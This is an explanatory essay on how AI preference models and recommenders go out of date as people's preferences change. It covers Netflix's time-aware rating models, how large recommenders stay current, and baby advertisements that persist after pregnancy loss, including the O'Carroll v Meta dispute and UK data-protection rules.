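# Updating AI Models of Human Preferences as Those Preferences Change

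## What a preference model is and how it goes out of date

Many AI systems use a record of what people want to decide what to do. A shop's website keeps one for each customer, a video app keeps one for each viewer, and the companies behind chat assistants train them on people's recorded judgements about which answers are better. These records are often not updated when people's preferences change. For example, someone buys a toilet seat online, and the shop keeps recommending toilet seats for weeks even though the customer no longer wants one.

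Lucidworks, in *How Amazon Can Fix Its Recommendations*, points out that customers who buy shoes or old vinyl records often do want more of them. So a purchase can be evidence that a want is strong or that it is over, depending on the product, and a shop that has the purchase data can still misinterpret it. Digital Trends reports a different cause of the same annoyance in online advertising, where the systems that place advertisements can lag behind the systems that hold the relevant data, or fail to see that data at all.

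### Preference models and reward functions

A *preference model* is whatever a system stores or learns about what a person or group wants, which it uses to choose its actions. It can be as simple as a list of topics. Instagram now shows users a summary of the topics its software has inferred they like, a feature announced in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users can ask for more or less of each topic or type in new ones. The company's stated reason for the feature is "Your interests change".

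A *static* preference model is one that a system keeps using unchanged after it is built, even when people's preferences change. *Updating* means revising the model using newer evidence about what people want. An *outdated preference* is one that the model still includes but the person no longer has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue for a much wider definition, which covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. The wide definition suits recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, posts, products or advertisements to show each user. These systems work mainly from *revealed* preferences, which engineers infer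 from clicks and purchases, and much less from *stated* preferences, which people report when asked. Franklin and colleagues say that industry has largely given up on users' ratings because they predict behaviour less well. But people can click out of a habit they would disown, so a model that is fully up to date on what someone does can still be wrong about what they would say they want.

The usual mathematical form of a preference model is a *reward function*: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Nobody can read these numbers off a person's mind, so engineers work backwards from choices. The most common assumption about how choices arise, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is that people are "noisily rational". The probability that a person makes choice $c$ rises with how good the result would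 be for them:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the value the person can expect from choice $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With only two options, A and B, the odds of picking A are $\exp(\beta(U(A) - U(B)))$. If someone picks A four times out of five, the odds are 4 to 1, so $\beta(U(A) - U(B)) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Repeating this over many pairs gives a reward function.

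A *reward model* is a reward function that developers learn from people's judgements in this way and then use to train an AI system. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

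The formula ignores when each choice was made. Suppose someone chose A over B four times out of five last year, and B over A four times out of five this year. If the two years are pooled, the choices split evenly and the estimated gap in value is zero. The fitted model then treats the person as indifferent, even though they had a clear preference in each year, because the formula can only account for the disagreement between the years as noise.

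Builders of preference models have long known that people change, but they have mostly modelled preferences as fixed because this makes the problem tractable. If preferences stay the same, every observation is evidence about the same thing, and "do better" has a clear meaning. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, grant that the assumption "enables formal modeling" but reject it as a description of people. Tan and colleagues think it reasonable when a system deals with someone briefly and in isolation from their wider social life. Treating preferences as fixed is still normal practice. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most RLHF pipelines train a single reward model on everyone's pooled judgements, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that alignment methods generally collect those judgements in one episode. *Stayin' Aligned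 Over Time* (2026) identifies a related underlying assumption that people can judge an answer properly as soon as they see it, before they have acted on it.

### How preferences change

People's wants change in several ways, and a preference model can cope with some of them much more easily than others.

A person's preferences can change because they learn more about how to get what they already wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. If they stop believing that, they may well switch brands, though they still want healthy teeth. Preferences can also change with circumstances, as when someone buys a new toilet seat and no longer needs one. In a grimmer case, which Tan and colleagues take from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, people's wants shrink to fit what is available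 to them.

Preferences can drift slowly for no reason, as when a person tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. They can also change for reasons, as when someone thinks harder about what they value, finds that two of their wishes conflict, and gives one up. People also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practising an art form so that they will come to appreciate it. Other people, advertisers and AI systems change our preferences too. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences shape behaviour and behaviour also shapes preferences, so software that gets people to click on something may leave them liking it more.

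The toothpaste buyer fits a model with one hidden true preference, $\theta$. This preference stays the same while the person's beliefs improve, so every choice they make is evidence about the same $\theta$, with later choices usually the better evidence, and the system only has to keep collecting it. This is why aiming at what people would want if they were better informed looks like a natural fix. New circumstances also fit the model, provided the reward function takes them as an input. For example, "wants a toilet seat when the old one is broken" is true of the same customer before and after the purchase. Reflection fits less easily, because there would have to be a definite answer to what the person would conclude after enough thought, and the system would have to work it out before they did.

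In the mustard example, $\theta$ itself has changed since last year, and last year's purchases were good evidence of the old $\theta$. The later preference is in no sense better informed than the earlier one, as Tan and colleagues say of drift, deliberate change and personal transformation. A system that assumes a single hidden preference doesn't fit this case, because it has to treat either the old choices or the new ones as mistakes.

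A genuine change in one preference also leaves the buyer's other preferences uncertain until the system observes them. Suppose the buyer used to rank three mustards A, B, C, and now prefers C to A. The new ranking might be C, A, B or C, B, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that one observed reversal does not determine the rest of the ranking.

Some economists would say that the mustard story never really happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, which look like changes of preference, are compatible with stable underlying preferences and changes in prices and income. After that, economists largely dropped the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons to think they were too quick:

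1. Many successful explanations of behaviour, such as those that appeal to habit or parental influence, treat preferences as changing.
2. Behaviour shifts with blood sugar, hormones and age.
3. Most people can remember wanting different things.
4. Ideas like self-restraint make little sense if nothing in a person's motivation can change.

These are good reasons, though a determined defender of stable preferences could probably reinterpret most of the evidence. This dispute hardly matters for preference models. Stigler and Becker treat only underlying preferences as constant, whereas a shop stores a customer's liking for a brand, which goes out of date whichever side is right.

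How fast a preference model goes out of date depends on what it stores. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and identities, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Hunger can change short-term wants within an hour. Abstract values last much longer, and across a population they shift partly as new generations replace old ones.

### Three things that "updating" can mean

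The simplest way to update a model is to add new data to it. This is enough for learning, but it can fail when preferences genuinely change. In the example of the person who switched from A to B, the model was only indifferent between the two after a full year of new choices.

Another kind is to model the change itself, so that old evidence counts for less. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use about the simplest rule there is. If $M_t$ is an assistant's model of a person's values at step $t$, and $V_t$ is what the person actually values then,

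$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

Each update blends the old model with the current evidence, with weight $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) on the evidence and $1 - \lambda$ on the old model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an observation loses half its influence in about seven steps. If the person's preferences drift at a steady speed, the model eventually lags behind them by a fixed distance, equal to the speed divided by $\lambda$. This is ten steps of drift at $\lambda = 0.1$ and a hundred at $\lambda = 0.01$. If the preferences change suddenly, about a third of the gap remains after ten steps at $\lambda = 0.1$.

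The formula assumes that the system observes $V_t$ exactly, but real systems observe clicks and answers, which vary from day to day for no lasting reason. A high $\lambda$ makes the model follow this variation as well as real changes in preferences. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in language models, where developers give older human judgements less weight.

Updating can also mean changing which of a person's preferences count, and no amount of data can settle that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Even if the assistant's model of what Alice wanted then and wants now were perfect, it would still need to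 be told which preference to follow.

### Two readings of "do what people want"

Preference models go out of date partly because an instruction to follow someone's preferences is ambiguous. Suppose a man asks a florist to send his mother her favourite flowers every year, and her favourites are currently lilies. The florist could send lilies every year, or could check each spring what her favourites are. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the particular thing) and the second *de dicto* (about whatever fits the description). A static preference model takes the *de re* reading, with the particular things fixed at training time.

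Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* uses the distinction to define an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them. The AI is aligned on the *de dicto* reading because it was trying to do what the user wanted. By this definition, a system with an outdated model of its user's preferences can still be aligned. Christiano also expects such a system to try to find out what the user's preferences are, which gives it a reason to recheck its model.

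Even the *de dicto* reading, "whatever they want now", which seems the better one, is not always a clear instruction either. Many people offered one apple in 50 days or two apples in 51 would choose the two. If they are asked again on day 50, some of them will take the one apple immediately. They have learned nothing new and their tastes are the same, but the date is closer. A system that always follows the newest preference will act on the impatient choice and override the earlier plan to wait.

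### The argument for a duty to update

The case that builders are obliged to keep preference models current, and are not merely wise to do so, needs four premises:

1. People's preferences change after a system has learned them.
2. A system with a static preference model then makes errors: it acts on things people no longer want.
3. Those errors cost people something.
4. The builders could avoid the errors by updating, at a reasonable price.
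5. Therefore, the builders ought to update.

There is good evidence that people's preferences change, though some kinds change much faster than others. Anyone with dated records can test whether a static model then makes errors by freezing a model and comparing its predictions with people's later choices. A model used for only an afternoon usually won't become outdated in this way.

Whether builders could keep preference models more up to date is mostly a question of engineering and money. But deciding whether the improvement is worth it also requires a value judgement, because a system has to keep monitoring people to track changes in their preferences.

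The claim about harm is partly empirical and partly ethical. Unwanted recommendations can be counted, but whether they make the person worse off, and by enough to matter, is an ethical question. The final step is entirely ethical and relies on a principle that the list leaves unstated, roughly that people who can easily avoid making others worse off ought to do so.

The argument is weakest in the case of Alice's assistant. Her preference changed, a static model would act on the old one, and her assistant could easily follow the new one. Even so, the assistant's refusal to order the burger may not make Alice worse off. That depends on which of her preferences should count, and the argument rests on the unstated assumption that the latest one should.

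## Netflix film ratings: modelling tastes that drift

Netflix's old film ratings are a good test of whether static preference models make errors, because every rating has a date. The company released them for a public contest that offered $1 million for predicting ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Yehuda Koren (2009) used them to compare models that ignore dates with models that allow for people changing over time.

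The data consists of over 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about half a million customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005, or roughly 200 ratings per customer. Koren tested how well the models predicted more than 1.4 million further ratings, each made later than the same customer's training ratings.

Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. RMSE is in stars, and lower is better.

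### A static prediction

The simplest prediction ignores what kind of film it is and what kind of films the person likes. It adds three numbers:

$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far user $u$ tends to rate above or below that average, and $b_i$ is how far film $i$ tends to score above or below it. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above it, and a user called Joe rates 0.3 below it. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is $3.7 + 0.5 - 0.3 = 3.9$ stars.

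To add taste, the model gives each film a list of numbers $q_i$ and each user a matching list $p_u$. One number might stand for romance and another for action, though many of the numbers that the software learns have no obvious meaning. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well the film suits the person:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

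Suppose *Titanic* has 0.8 for romance and 0.5 for action, while Joe has 0.5 for romance and −0.4 for action (these numbers are invented). The match is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which raises the prediction to 4.1 stars. The software finds all such numbers by minimising the squared error on the training ratings, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise.

### Letting the user change

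Koren then made most of these numbers depend on the date $t$. A film's popularity changes slowly, so Koren divided the six years into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate adjustment for each period. People needed finer treatment:

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

$$\mathrm{dev}_u(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t - t_u)\,|t - t_u|^{0.4}$$

The first term is the user's lasting tendency. In the second, $t_u$ is the average date of the user's ratings, and $\alpha_u$ sets how fast the user becomes more generous or harsher. The power of 0.4, which worked best in Koren's tests, makes the drift slow down with distance from $t_u$. The last term, $b_{u,t}$, applies to a single day.

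Suppose Joe is getting harsher, with $\alpha_u = -0.02$. Four hundred days after his average rating date, $\mathrm{dev}_u(t) = 400^{0.4} \approx 11$, so the drift is about −0.22. Leaving taste aside, his predicted rating for *Titanic* falls from 3.9 stars on the average date to 3.68. Four hundred days before the average date, it would have been 4.12. A static model predicts 3.9 throughout, which is too low early on and too high later.

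Joe's tastes can drift as well. Koren gave every entry $k$ in the taste list the same three parts:

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + p_{uk,t}$$

If Joe's liking for romance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over the same period, his match with *Titanic* drops from 0.2 to −0.04, and the full prediction goes from 4.1 to 3.64 stars. Of that 0.46-star fall, 0.24 comes from the change in his taste for romance and 0.22 from his harsher rating. Only the change in taste can affect which film the system should recommend to him, because harsher rating lowers the prediction for every film equally. The film's list $q_i$ stays fixed, since a film does not change after its release.

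Koren's full model, timeSVD++, also uses information about which films a person chose to rate, whatever score they gave. Its static counterpart is SVD++. The errors on the test ratings were as follows, where the last two models describe tastes with 200 numbers per person:

| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Averages and deviations only, all fixed | 0.9799 |
| Film deviations vary | 0.9771 |
| User deviations also drift | 0.9731 |
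| One-day user effects added | 0.9605 |
| With tastes, all fixed (SVD++) | 0.8911 |
| With tastes, varying over time (timeSVD++) | 0.8799 |

Static models make avoidable errors, but timeSVD++ improves on SVD++ by only about 1.3 percent. Koren cites evidence that small gains in RMSE can noticeably improve the top few film recommendations. Such gains were also hard to get in other ways. A model with time-aware tastes and only 10 numbers per person had an error of 0.8971, lower than the 0.9009 of an ordinary static model with 200.

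In the simpler models, accounting for one-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as accounting for gradual drift. Koren suggests that these effects reflect people's moods, the influence of one rating on the next, or different members of a household using the same account. None of these is a lasting change in what someone likes, and the one-day term keeps the software from treating a single evening's bad mood as one. Telling temporary changes from lasting ones is also a problem when people's answers to moral questions fluctuate.

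The error of timeSVD++ was about 7.5 percent below Cinematch's 0.9514. Communications of the ACM (2009) reported that Koren's seven-person team had passed the 10 percent target with a 10.05 percent improvement. Koren's job was to refine the part of the model that dealt with time. The magazine version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* credits these methods with a significant role in the winning solution.

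### Why discounting old ratings made predictions worse

An obvious way to follow changing tastes is to give old ratings less weight. A *time window* drops all ratings from before a certain date, while *decay* gradually reduces a rating's weight as it ages, as in the blending rule of Tomašev and colleagues.

Koren tried many rates of decay on two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the decay became gentler and were best with no decay. This is surprising because the same data showed that people's tastes and rating habits did change.

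Part of the explanation is that many old preferences persist. Old ratings also contain information about films. Suppose Joe gave five stars to two submarine films in the same week of 2001 and has since lost interest in submarines. Those ratings no longer describe Joe well, but they are still evidence that people who like one of the films tend to like the other, which helps the system recommend the second film to someone who has just discovered the first. Discounting Joe's old ratings loses this evidence for everybody, and the system has only about 200 ratings per customer to learn from.

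Koren did use decay in one model, which predicts a person's rating of a film from their ratings of related films. The model multiplies the influence of an old rating by $e^{-\beta_u \Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the rating and $\beta_u$ is a rate learned for each user. If a user's ratings lose half their influence every year, a five-year-old rating has about 3 percent of its original influence. Together with drifting user and film deviations, this decay reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. But Koren still counted errors on old and new ratings equally when fitting the model. An old rating therefore had less effect on predictions of the user's current ratings, but counted fully as evidence about which films are related.

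When updating a preference model, it is often better to keep the old evidence, with its date, and model what has changed since. A shop that deletes last year's purchase records, for example, cannot tell a new interest from one that returns every winter.

Decay is not always a mistake. *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025) notes that the most recent data is usually the better guide to current preferences, and describes a popularity measure in which each interaction loses half its weight after a set time. In *Is Sliding Window All You Need?*, Chakrabarty and Pal (2026) trained a recommender on shoppers' behaviour and moved its training window back over their older actions. This improved its ranking of the next item by about 6 percent compared with a model trained without the sliding window, but training took five times as long. Older history also helped in an earlier Netflix study, but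 there the best results came from mixing in extra training on recent behaviour, which gave Chakrabarty and Pal smaller gains. They think the difference depends partly on how fast people's interests drift. That seems right, so engineers have to measure the best rate of decay for each dataset.

### Ratings can change when tastes do not

In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. A system that took ratings at face value would have concluded that customers had suddenly started to like films more. Koren considered three other explanations:

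1. Netflix had become better at matching people with films, through better recommendations or a better website.
2. People had started to use the stars differently, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels. Five stars might once have meant "superb movie" and later "loved it", which is easier to earn.
3. Most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers might have been less discerning than the early adopters.

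The third explanation fails because ratings from people who had joined before 2003 also rose. To examine the other two, Koren split the predictions of timeSVD++ into the match between people's tastes and the films they rated, and everything else. The match improved steadily from early 2004, which is consistent with recommendations getting better. Cinematch's suggestions drove 60 percent of Netflix's rentals, so improving them could have greatly affected what people watched and rated. The rest jumped once, in early 2004, which is consistent with a change in how people used the stars.

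Koren concluded that both things had probably happened, but the change of labels was only a hypothesis about what caused the change in the rating scale. The split cannot prove it, since a general rise in enthusiasm for films would show up in the same part of the model. Still, it would be odd for half a million people to become more enthusiastic at the same moment.

Neither of the remaining explanations requires a change in anyone's tastes. Someone with fixed tastes gives higher ratings when they see films that suit them better, or when five stars comes to mean a lower standard. A system that updates on the raw ratings would wrongly record a change in preferences.

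### How large recommenders stay current now

Koren worked with a fixed set of past ratings. Large recommenders in 2025 and 2026 learn mostly from what people watch, click and buy, and new data arrives constantly. Companies keep these systems current by giving them each person's latest behaviour and by retraining the models.

The food-delivery and services app Meituan combines a stored history, which runs up to the previous day, with a live stream of the user's actions at each request, according to *SessionRec* (2025). *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in Yandex's advertising system. A large model condenses up to about 8,000 past events into a summary of the user, and a small, fast model adds the most recent ones. In the paper's tests, the latest 200 events alone improved click prediction by 7.29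 points on the scale it used. The full history improved it by 16.2 points but was too slow to process on every request. The summary and recent events together improved it by 12.3 points, so here too the older history was worth keeping.

Netflix now has a recommender built on a language model, which takes a person's viewing history as text. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) give the model a detailed account of recent and medium-term viewing, but either leave out older viewing or summarise it briefly, because processing text takes a lot of computation. They also leave out some recent events, such as very short plays, because these are weak evidence of what someone likes.

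Retraining updates what the model has learned from everyone's behaviour. In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) report that Netflix trains on 2 trillion units of recorded behaviour in each cycle. Starting from the previous model and training it only on new data takes less computation, but *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that the model may then lose what it learned earlier. Li and colleagues' system is a compromise in which Netflix seldom retrains the underlying language model but more often retrains the part that ranks films, to keep up with new releases and members' latest interests.

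Frequent retraining also creates work elsewhere at Netflix, because other software uses the lists of numbers that a recommender learns for users and films, and the meaning of those numbers changes every time the model is trained from scratch. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) gives an example in which daily retraining would mean recalculating about 900 million user records a day, and presents a way to convert each new set of numbers to a common scale. After conversion, users' similarity to their earlier selves, where 1 means no change, was 0.82 after two weeks and 0.75 after four, while films' similarity stayed at 0.82. This fits Koren's assumption that mainly the people change.

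### What delay costs

Several companies have measured how much accuracy these systems lose when their predictions are out of date. Xu and colleagues replayed Netflix data as if the system were using predictions it had made one or two days earlier. They scored the predictions by how near the top of the list the right title appeared. The score for short-term viewing fell by 31 percent after 24 hours and by 41 percent after 48, while the score for long-term taste fell by at most 4 percent.

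Much of the short-term loss has little to do with changing tastes. If a system predicts on Monday that someone will watch a certain film next, and they watch it that evening, the prediction is useless on Tuesday even though they still like the same kind of film. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss without faster updates. They trained the model to predict several future choices instead of only the next one, which improved the scores by 22 to 28 percent with predictions up to 48 hours old.

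At Yandex, Ovchinnikov and colleagues found that using a five-day-old summary of a user reduced the improvement in click prediction by only 0.38 points, while using a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40. They therefore refresh a person's summary when that person clicks an advertisement, and everyone else's once a week. *X-split Argus* (2026) reports a similar pattern over a shorter period, in which a click-prediction model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day since its training data ended, even with up-to-date user histories. Its developers now retrain it daily.

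Some systems update much faster. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models on data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Going an hour without updates reduced accuracy by 1.29 percent compared with updating every ten minutes. New videos and passing trends probably explain this drop better than changes in people's tastes within that hour, so the figure overstates how fast preferences change.

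Experiments on live users also support frequent updates. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a ten-day test on the shopping site Taobao, in which daily updates to the model that suggests searches increased the share of suggestions that people clicked. *KuaFu* (2026) reports a longer test, in which a shopping recommender switched from profiles covering one year of behaviour, refreshed monthly, to profiles covering two years, refreshed weekly. Sales rose by 1.37 percent. The developers also changed how they built the profiles, so the faster refresh may explain only part of the gain. But the new profiles combined a longer memory with more frequent updates, an approach that Koren's results support.

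### Why the harm is mostly irrelevance

These companies measured clicks, sales and accuracy, which mainly show how delay hurts the business. When a system relies on an outdated preference, viewers usually see a row of films they don't want to watch. They scroll past it or, at worst, waste an evening on a bad film.

People mind outdated recommendations to some extent. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter for out-of-date items in Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles. The filter reduced users' complaints about stale content by 54.9 percent. It dealt with old articles rather than old tastes, but the experience is similar because in both cases the feed shows people things that no longer interest them.

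The film case gives good support to three premises of the argument for a duty to update: preferences change, static models make errors as a result, and builders can avoid some of those errors with reasonable effort. It gives much less support to the premise about harm. A slightly worse list of films does each person very little harm, even if the total over hundreds of millions of viewers is large. Recommenders that alter people's tastes raise a more serious worry, but more frequent updating would not remove it. If Netflix had never adjusted to Joe's fading interest in romance, he would have had a reason to complain about the service, but hardly a moral grievance.

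## Baby advertisements after a pregnancy loss

An outdated advertising profile can cause real distress. In 2025 the BBC, in *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss*, reported on British women who kept seeing advertisements for baby products after a miscarriage or stillbirth. They directed much of their criticism at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

Sammi Claxon had searched online for what newly pregnant women want to know, and soon saw advertisements for expectant mothers. The advertisements continued after she miscarried in 2021. She had four more miscarriages over the next three years, and left social media to protect her mental health.

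Hayley Dawe was expecting twins and lost both. Leaving Facebook was not an option for her because she had found other women there who had been through the same thing. She looked through the advertising topics that Facebook lets users turn down and found wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy. She marked some pregnancy advertisements as spam, but three weeks later she was still seeing them. A video she took of her feed showed four in just over 20 seconds.

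Meta told the BBC that it takes these concerns seriously, that its systems "aren't perfect", and that it is working on the "sensitivity and accuracy" of its advertising. It said it encourages people to opt out of certain categories, but Dawe had looked for the category and not found it. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, said the spam button "was not connected to anything". His description fits Dawe's experience, though he left in 2021 and the button may have changed since.

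The BBC spoke to only a few women and did not measure how common the problem is. It could affect many people, though. *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) reports that one in four pregnancies ends in loss.

### Why the advertisements continue

According to Golpayegani, a few searches or the installation of a pregnancy-tracking app is enough to trigger baby advertisements. The advertisements then follow the expected course of the pregnancy, from yoga classes and stretch-mark oils to nursery furniture. So the system keeps updating its profile of the user, but on the timetable of a pregnancy that may already have ended.

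An advertising system receives very little evidence that it should stop showing baby advertisements after a pregnancy loss. Companies keep the details of these systems private, but simple arithmetic shows why stopping is harder than starting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pregnant women search for something about pregnancy on one day in five, and other women on one day in a hundred. A day with such a search multiplies the odds that a woman is pregnant by $0.2/0.01 = 20$. A day without one multiplies them by $0.8/0.99 \approx 0.81$. It therefore takes about 14 days without a search to cancel one day with a search, and about ten weeks to cancel five.

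Many women keep searching online after a pregnancy loss. All three women whose stories the BBC told at length went online for support. Software that only matches topics may count a search about miscarriage, or membership of a pregnancy-loss group, as a sign of continued interest in pregnancy.

Other companies may have made the same inference, and correcting one company's profile does not correct theirs. Rhiannon Lawson, whose son was stillborn at 22 weeks, told the BBC that pregnancy apps still sent her milestone notifications and baby shops still offered her discounts. A chat assistant that remembers a due date could make the same mistake.

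The women may not have changed their minds about wanting a child. Dawe's circumstances had changed, and the system missed it, but recording that she was no longer interested in babies could also have been wrong. Lawson became pregnant again after a miscarriage, and that second pregnancy ended in stillbirth. Hayley Compton, who writes in the same BBC article about her daughter's stillbirth, has since had two children. To handle this well, an advertising system would need to register that one pregnancy had ended without assuming anything about the next.

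The women did have one new wish, for the advertisements to stop. Dawe expressed it by pressing a button, so in her case the system did not need to infer it.

### O'Carroll v Meta

The best-known legal challenge to this kind of advertising came from Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner whose profile was correct. She found out that she was pregnant in 2017, and within weeks Facebook was showing her advertisements about babies and motherhood. She explained in the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight* that this happened before she had told people in her private life, and that she found it "unnerving".

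In 2021 O'Carroll wrote to Meta to object to its use of her personal data for direct marketing. Meta rejected her objection, and in 2022 she sued in the High Court. UK law gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, so the dispute was about whether Facebook's targeted advertisements count as direct marketing. Meta argued that they do not, because advertisers can only target groups of at least 100 people, not individuals.

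The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, intervened to assist the court and disagreed with Meta. It argued, as summarised in ICO's *O'Carroll v Meta*, that direct marketing means advertising "directed to particular individuals" and that Meta's targeted advertising fits this definition. In its view, O'Carroll therefore had an absolute right to object to both the use of her data for direct marketing and the profiling behind it. The ICO added that its submissions were not a formal finding that Meta had broken the law.

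The ICO's view seems right. If a company picks out 100 women because it has inferred that each is pregnant, it is using each woman's data to decide what she sees, and the size of the group makes little difference to her.

The parties settled in March 2025, days before the trial, so the court never decided the question. Meta agreed not to process O'Carroll's data for direct marketing or profile her for that purpose, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Meta agrees not to process tech expert's data for direct marketing purposes* (2025). Open Rights Group's *Meta opt-out* overstates the settlement when it says that by settling, Meta "admitted" that it must give all its users this right. O'Carroll's solicitor, Ravi Naik, told the Law Gazette that the settlement sets no legal precedent and that Meta maintains its position.

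Other users can still send Meta the same objection, and more than 10,000 had done so by the time of the BBC's later report. The ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) invites people to complain to the regulator if a company does not comply. But as far as O'Carroll and her lawyers knew, she was the only one of more than 50 million UK Facebook users whom Meta had stopped targeting.

In late September 2025, Meta announced another way for UK users to avoid advertisements, a subscription for £2.99 a month. Lawson thought it unreasonable to charge people to avoid upsetting content. Meta's general position is that "no business can be mandated to give away its services for free". The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the ICO's guidance on such "consent or pay" schemes leaves it unclear whether people will still be able to object free of charge.

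### Accuracy, correction and objection

O'Carroll relied on one of three parts of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) that bear on outdated profiles:

1. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for.
2. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
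3. Article 21 gives people the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The organisation must then stop.

It is less clear how the first two apply to interests that software has inferred. If a company's records describe a woman as pregnant after she has miscarried, they are plainly inaccurate. But if they describe her only as interested in pregnancy, the company could reply that this accurately summarizes what she searched for in the spring. Yet the company uses the record to choose what she sees today, and for that purpose it is out of date. Since the law ties accuracy to purpose, this is probably the better reading, but O'Carroll's case didn't test it.

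There may also be no such record. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how Meta has moved towards software that finds an audience without the advertiser naming any interest. The software uses people's past purchases and browsing, and how similar users responded to advertisements. It can show a woman pram advertisements even if the word "pregnancy" appears nowhere in her profile, which leaves her with nothing specific to correct.

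The right to object avoids both problems because the person doesn't have to show that anything is inaccurate. But it can stop more advertising than the person wants. O'Carroll's settlement ended all advertising based on her personal data, whereas someone in Dawe's position might only want to stop ads about one subject.

### Do the buttons work?

To avoid a single subject, people depend on the controls that companies provide, and researchers have tested several of these. The newest evidence is Meta's own paper, *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system behind Instagram's editable list of interests. When someone removes an interest, the system stores the removal separately from its own inferences, and later inferences cannot overwrite it. This is a sensible design for someone whose browsing still suggests an interest in a subject she wants to avoid.

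In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of the listed interests as accurate. Users rejected 41 percent of the remaining interests because they had viewed such content without being interested in it, which was the most common reason. Another 29 percent of the rejected interests had been real but temporary.

Interests that users remove still reappear in their recommendations. Guo and colleagues tested an extra measure that ranks posts lower when they are similar to what the user has removed. Compared with the existing filter alone, it reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 percent on the same day and by 24 percent after four weeks, so about three quarters of the reappearances remained at four weeks. The study covers only recommended posts and videos, not advertisements.

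TikTok's "Not Interested" button did one thing well, which was to reduce videos on an unwanted topic. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained automated accounts to watch cooking videos, then copied their viewing history to new accounts so that the copies differed only in what they did next. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed the button, which is about what an account with no history would see.

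Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the rejected subject again. They ran this test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The subject came back in 5 of the 15 runs after accounts had used the button, and in 11 of 15 after they had skipped videos instead. A woman who is pregnant again might welcome the subject's return, but a bereaved woman who finds it hard to look away from a video of a baby may produce the same signal.

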